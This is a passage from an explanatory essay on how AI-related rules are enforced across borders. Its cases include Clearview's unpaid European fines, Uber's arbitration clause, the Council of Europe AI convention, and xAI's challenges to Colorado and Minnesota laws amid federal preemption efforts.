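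The lead-authority system doesn't cover a company with no base in the EU, so each authority investigated the same database separately. Pi and colleagues note that Clearview also has no European assets that authorities could seize to cover its unpaid fines. They observe that regulators in this position can end up contesting AI "from below", much like the people they are supposed to protect.

In Britain, even deciding who had authority over Clearview took years. The data protection regulator fined the company about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

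American courts generally don't enforce another government's fines, but they often enforce a foreign judgment that orders one private party to compensate another. Europeans who won damages from Clearview in their own courts might therefore have a better chance of collecting than their regulators. They would first have to persuade an American judge that the European court had authority over the company, which Clearview would dispute.

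The GDPR requires many foreign companies to appoint a representative in the EU, and the AI Act has similar rules for foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A representative gives people somewhere to send a complaint and gives the regulator someone to contact. But a company that ignores fines can also ignore the duty to appoint one. An English court also ruled in 2021 that people can't sue a GDPR representative in place of the company. Representatives would be more useful if companies also had to provide a deposit or insurance that authorities could draw on.

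Seizing assets works only if the company has some that a court can reach, but these can include money its customers owe it. If a hospital in Lyon owes a foreign vendor €200,000, a French court may be able to order the hospital to pay the vendor's creditors instead. The Dutch authority has considered whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, which might make them more cautious about travelling to Europe.

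Banning a product can put much more pressure on a company that wants local customers than on one that doesn't. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority could act without waiting for another country because OpenAI had no European headquarters at the time. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after improving its privacy information and giving people a way to object. A ban would have little effect on Clearview, which says it has no customers in the EU.

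Authorities can also pursue customers within their reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without permission. An employer or a police force can't easily leave the country, so pursuing them is probably the most reliable way to keep a foreign system from making decisions about people locally, though it doesn't stop American police from searching a Swede's photograph.

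Clearview has had to concede more at home. In March 2025, an American judge approved a class action settlement that promised people in the United States a stake worth about $52 million at the time, or 23% of the company. Europeans in the same database were not part of the class.

### Contracts that send disputes abroad

Even when a company has local offices, its contract may require people to take any dispute to a distant court or a private arbitrator. David Heller delivered food for Uber Eats in Ontario, earning between C$400 and C$600 a week. When he sued over drivers' employment rights, Uber relied on a clause requiring mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process would have cost him US$14,500 in fees, most of a year's income, not including legal and travel costs.

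Heller had a right to bring his claim but couldn't afford to use it until 2020, when the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce the clause. The court found the clause unconscionable, meaning that Uber had taken unfair advantage of its stronger bargaining position.

Under EU law, consumers and employees can normally sue in the country where they live or work, and a clause they signed before the dispute can't remove that right. A self-employed driver falls outside both groups, but the GDPR lets him bring claims about his personal data where he lives.

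These clauses also affect people who never signed them. Suppose an employer in Lyon pays €40,000 to applicants whom a Texan vendor's software wrongly rejected. If the contract requires the employer to sue in Texas, where lawyers would cost €60,000, the employer will probably absorb the loss, and the vendor will have no financial reason to fix the software. A system in which deployers compensate people first and then recover the money from suppliers therefore depends on where deployers can sue.

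Companies have a fair reason for using the clauses, because a ten-person developer with customers in 40 countries can't defend itself in 40 legal systems. That argument is reasonable between two businesses that can negotiate, but much weaker when applied to a courier who had to accept the terms on his phone before he could start work.

### The Council of Europe convention

Treaties could reduce these differences by committing governments to offer similar remedies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention.

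Article 14 of the convention requires governments to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Governments must ensure that organisations document systems that could significantly affect those rights and, where appropriate, share this information with the people affected. The information must be enough for people to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards when a system significantly affects someone's human rights, and asks governments to try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

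This covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it includes decisions that a human makes but an AI system substantially informs. But governments only have to provide remedies that their existing international obligations require and that fit their own legal systems. They can also choose how to address private companies' use of AI. The convention doesn't create a court or make one country collect another's fines, so it would not have solved the Clearview problem.

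The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Many governments and the EU had signed it by the end of 2025, but it had not yet come into force, and an affected person cannot rely on a signature alone in court.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

People, trade unions and campaign groups can already use another international procedure against a multinational company. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises must each run a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints about companies' conduct. Complaints usually go to the contact point in the country where the problem occurred. If that country doesn't follow the guidelines, they can go to the one in the company's home country.

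The contact point decides whether to examine the complaint further, offers mediation, and publishes a statement at the end. It can't fine the company or make it attend. In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the British contact point that Gamma International had supplied surveillance software used against activists in Bahrain. The contact point could not confirm that Gamma had supplied the software, but it criticised the company for having no human rights policy and for failing to cooperate.

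Such a finding might embarrass a company that sells to governments or depends on investors, but it would probably not worry Clearview much after five European fines. For a rejected job applicant, the procedure is better for starting talks about changing a system than for recovering lost wages.

### Colorado, xAI and the federal government

Authorities can also clash within one country. Colorado's original AI law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued the state's attorney general on 9 April 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the law violated the US Constitution on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection grounds. xAI objected in particular to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity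 or redress historical discrimination.

The federal government intervened on xAI's side two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while permitting discrimination to promote diversity. The intervention was the Trump administration's first court action to limit states' power over AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* links the intervention to a December 2025 executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force.

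Colorado replaced the law in May with the narrower one that takes effect in January. But on 27 April, with the agreement of all sides, the court had already barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or any replacement passed in that session. The bar covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction and, as worded, protects others besides xAI.

xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the state's final rules to make that request. If Colorado adopted them on 19 November, as Staney reports, the deadline is 17 December. Suppose the judge rules on 1 March and refuses the injunction. The attorney general could then act on violations after 15 March, but not on an employer's refusal to review an application on 10 January. Since only he can enforce the new law, Coloradans will probably start the year with a right to human review that nobody can enforce.

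xAI may also need largely new arguments, because it aimed its complaint at the old duty to prevent discrimination. Federal officials have been slow to adjust as well. In July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal that still singled out the Colorado law after the state had repealed it.

When xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on software that generates fake nude images, the state did not agree to a pause. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department backed the company there too. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the court refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, but the ban has taken effect. A state that defends its law at once can therefore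 protect people even before a court decides whether the law is constitutional.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies and start lawsuits, but not to repeal a state law. EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its position is strongest against the president acting alone, because an agency can sometimes override state rules if Congress has given it that power.

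Congress could override state AI laws directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Trahan had revised her bill, and Transformer found that none of the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Meanwhile, states have continued to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

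A single national law would let an employer hiring in 20 states use one notice and one review procedure, and applicants wouldn't have to work out whether their rights depended on where they lived or where the job was. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal right to notice and review, applicants would lose the review those laws provide, while employers would still get uniform rules. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states add to it, although employers would then still face some differences between states.

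In April, a US State Department official called European fines on American technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in US-European economic relations, Sterling reports. A government that considers a fine unfair is unlikely to help collect it. European authorities will therefore depend mainly on the offices, customers and money that companies have in Europe.
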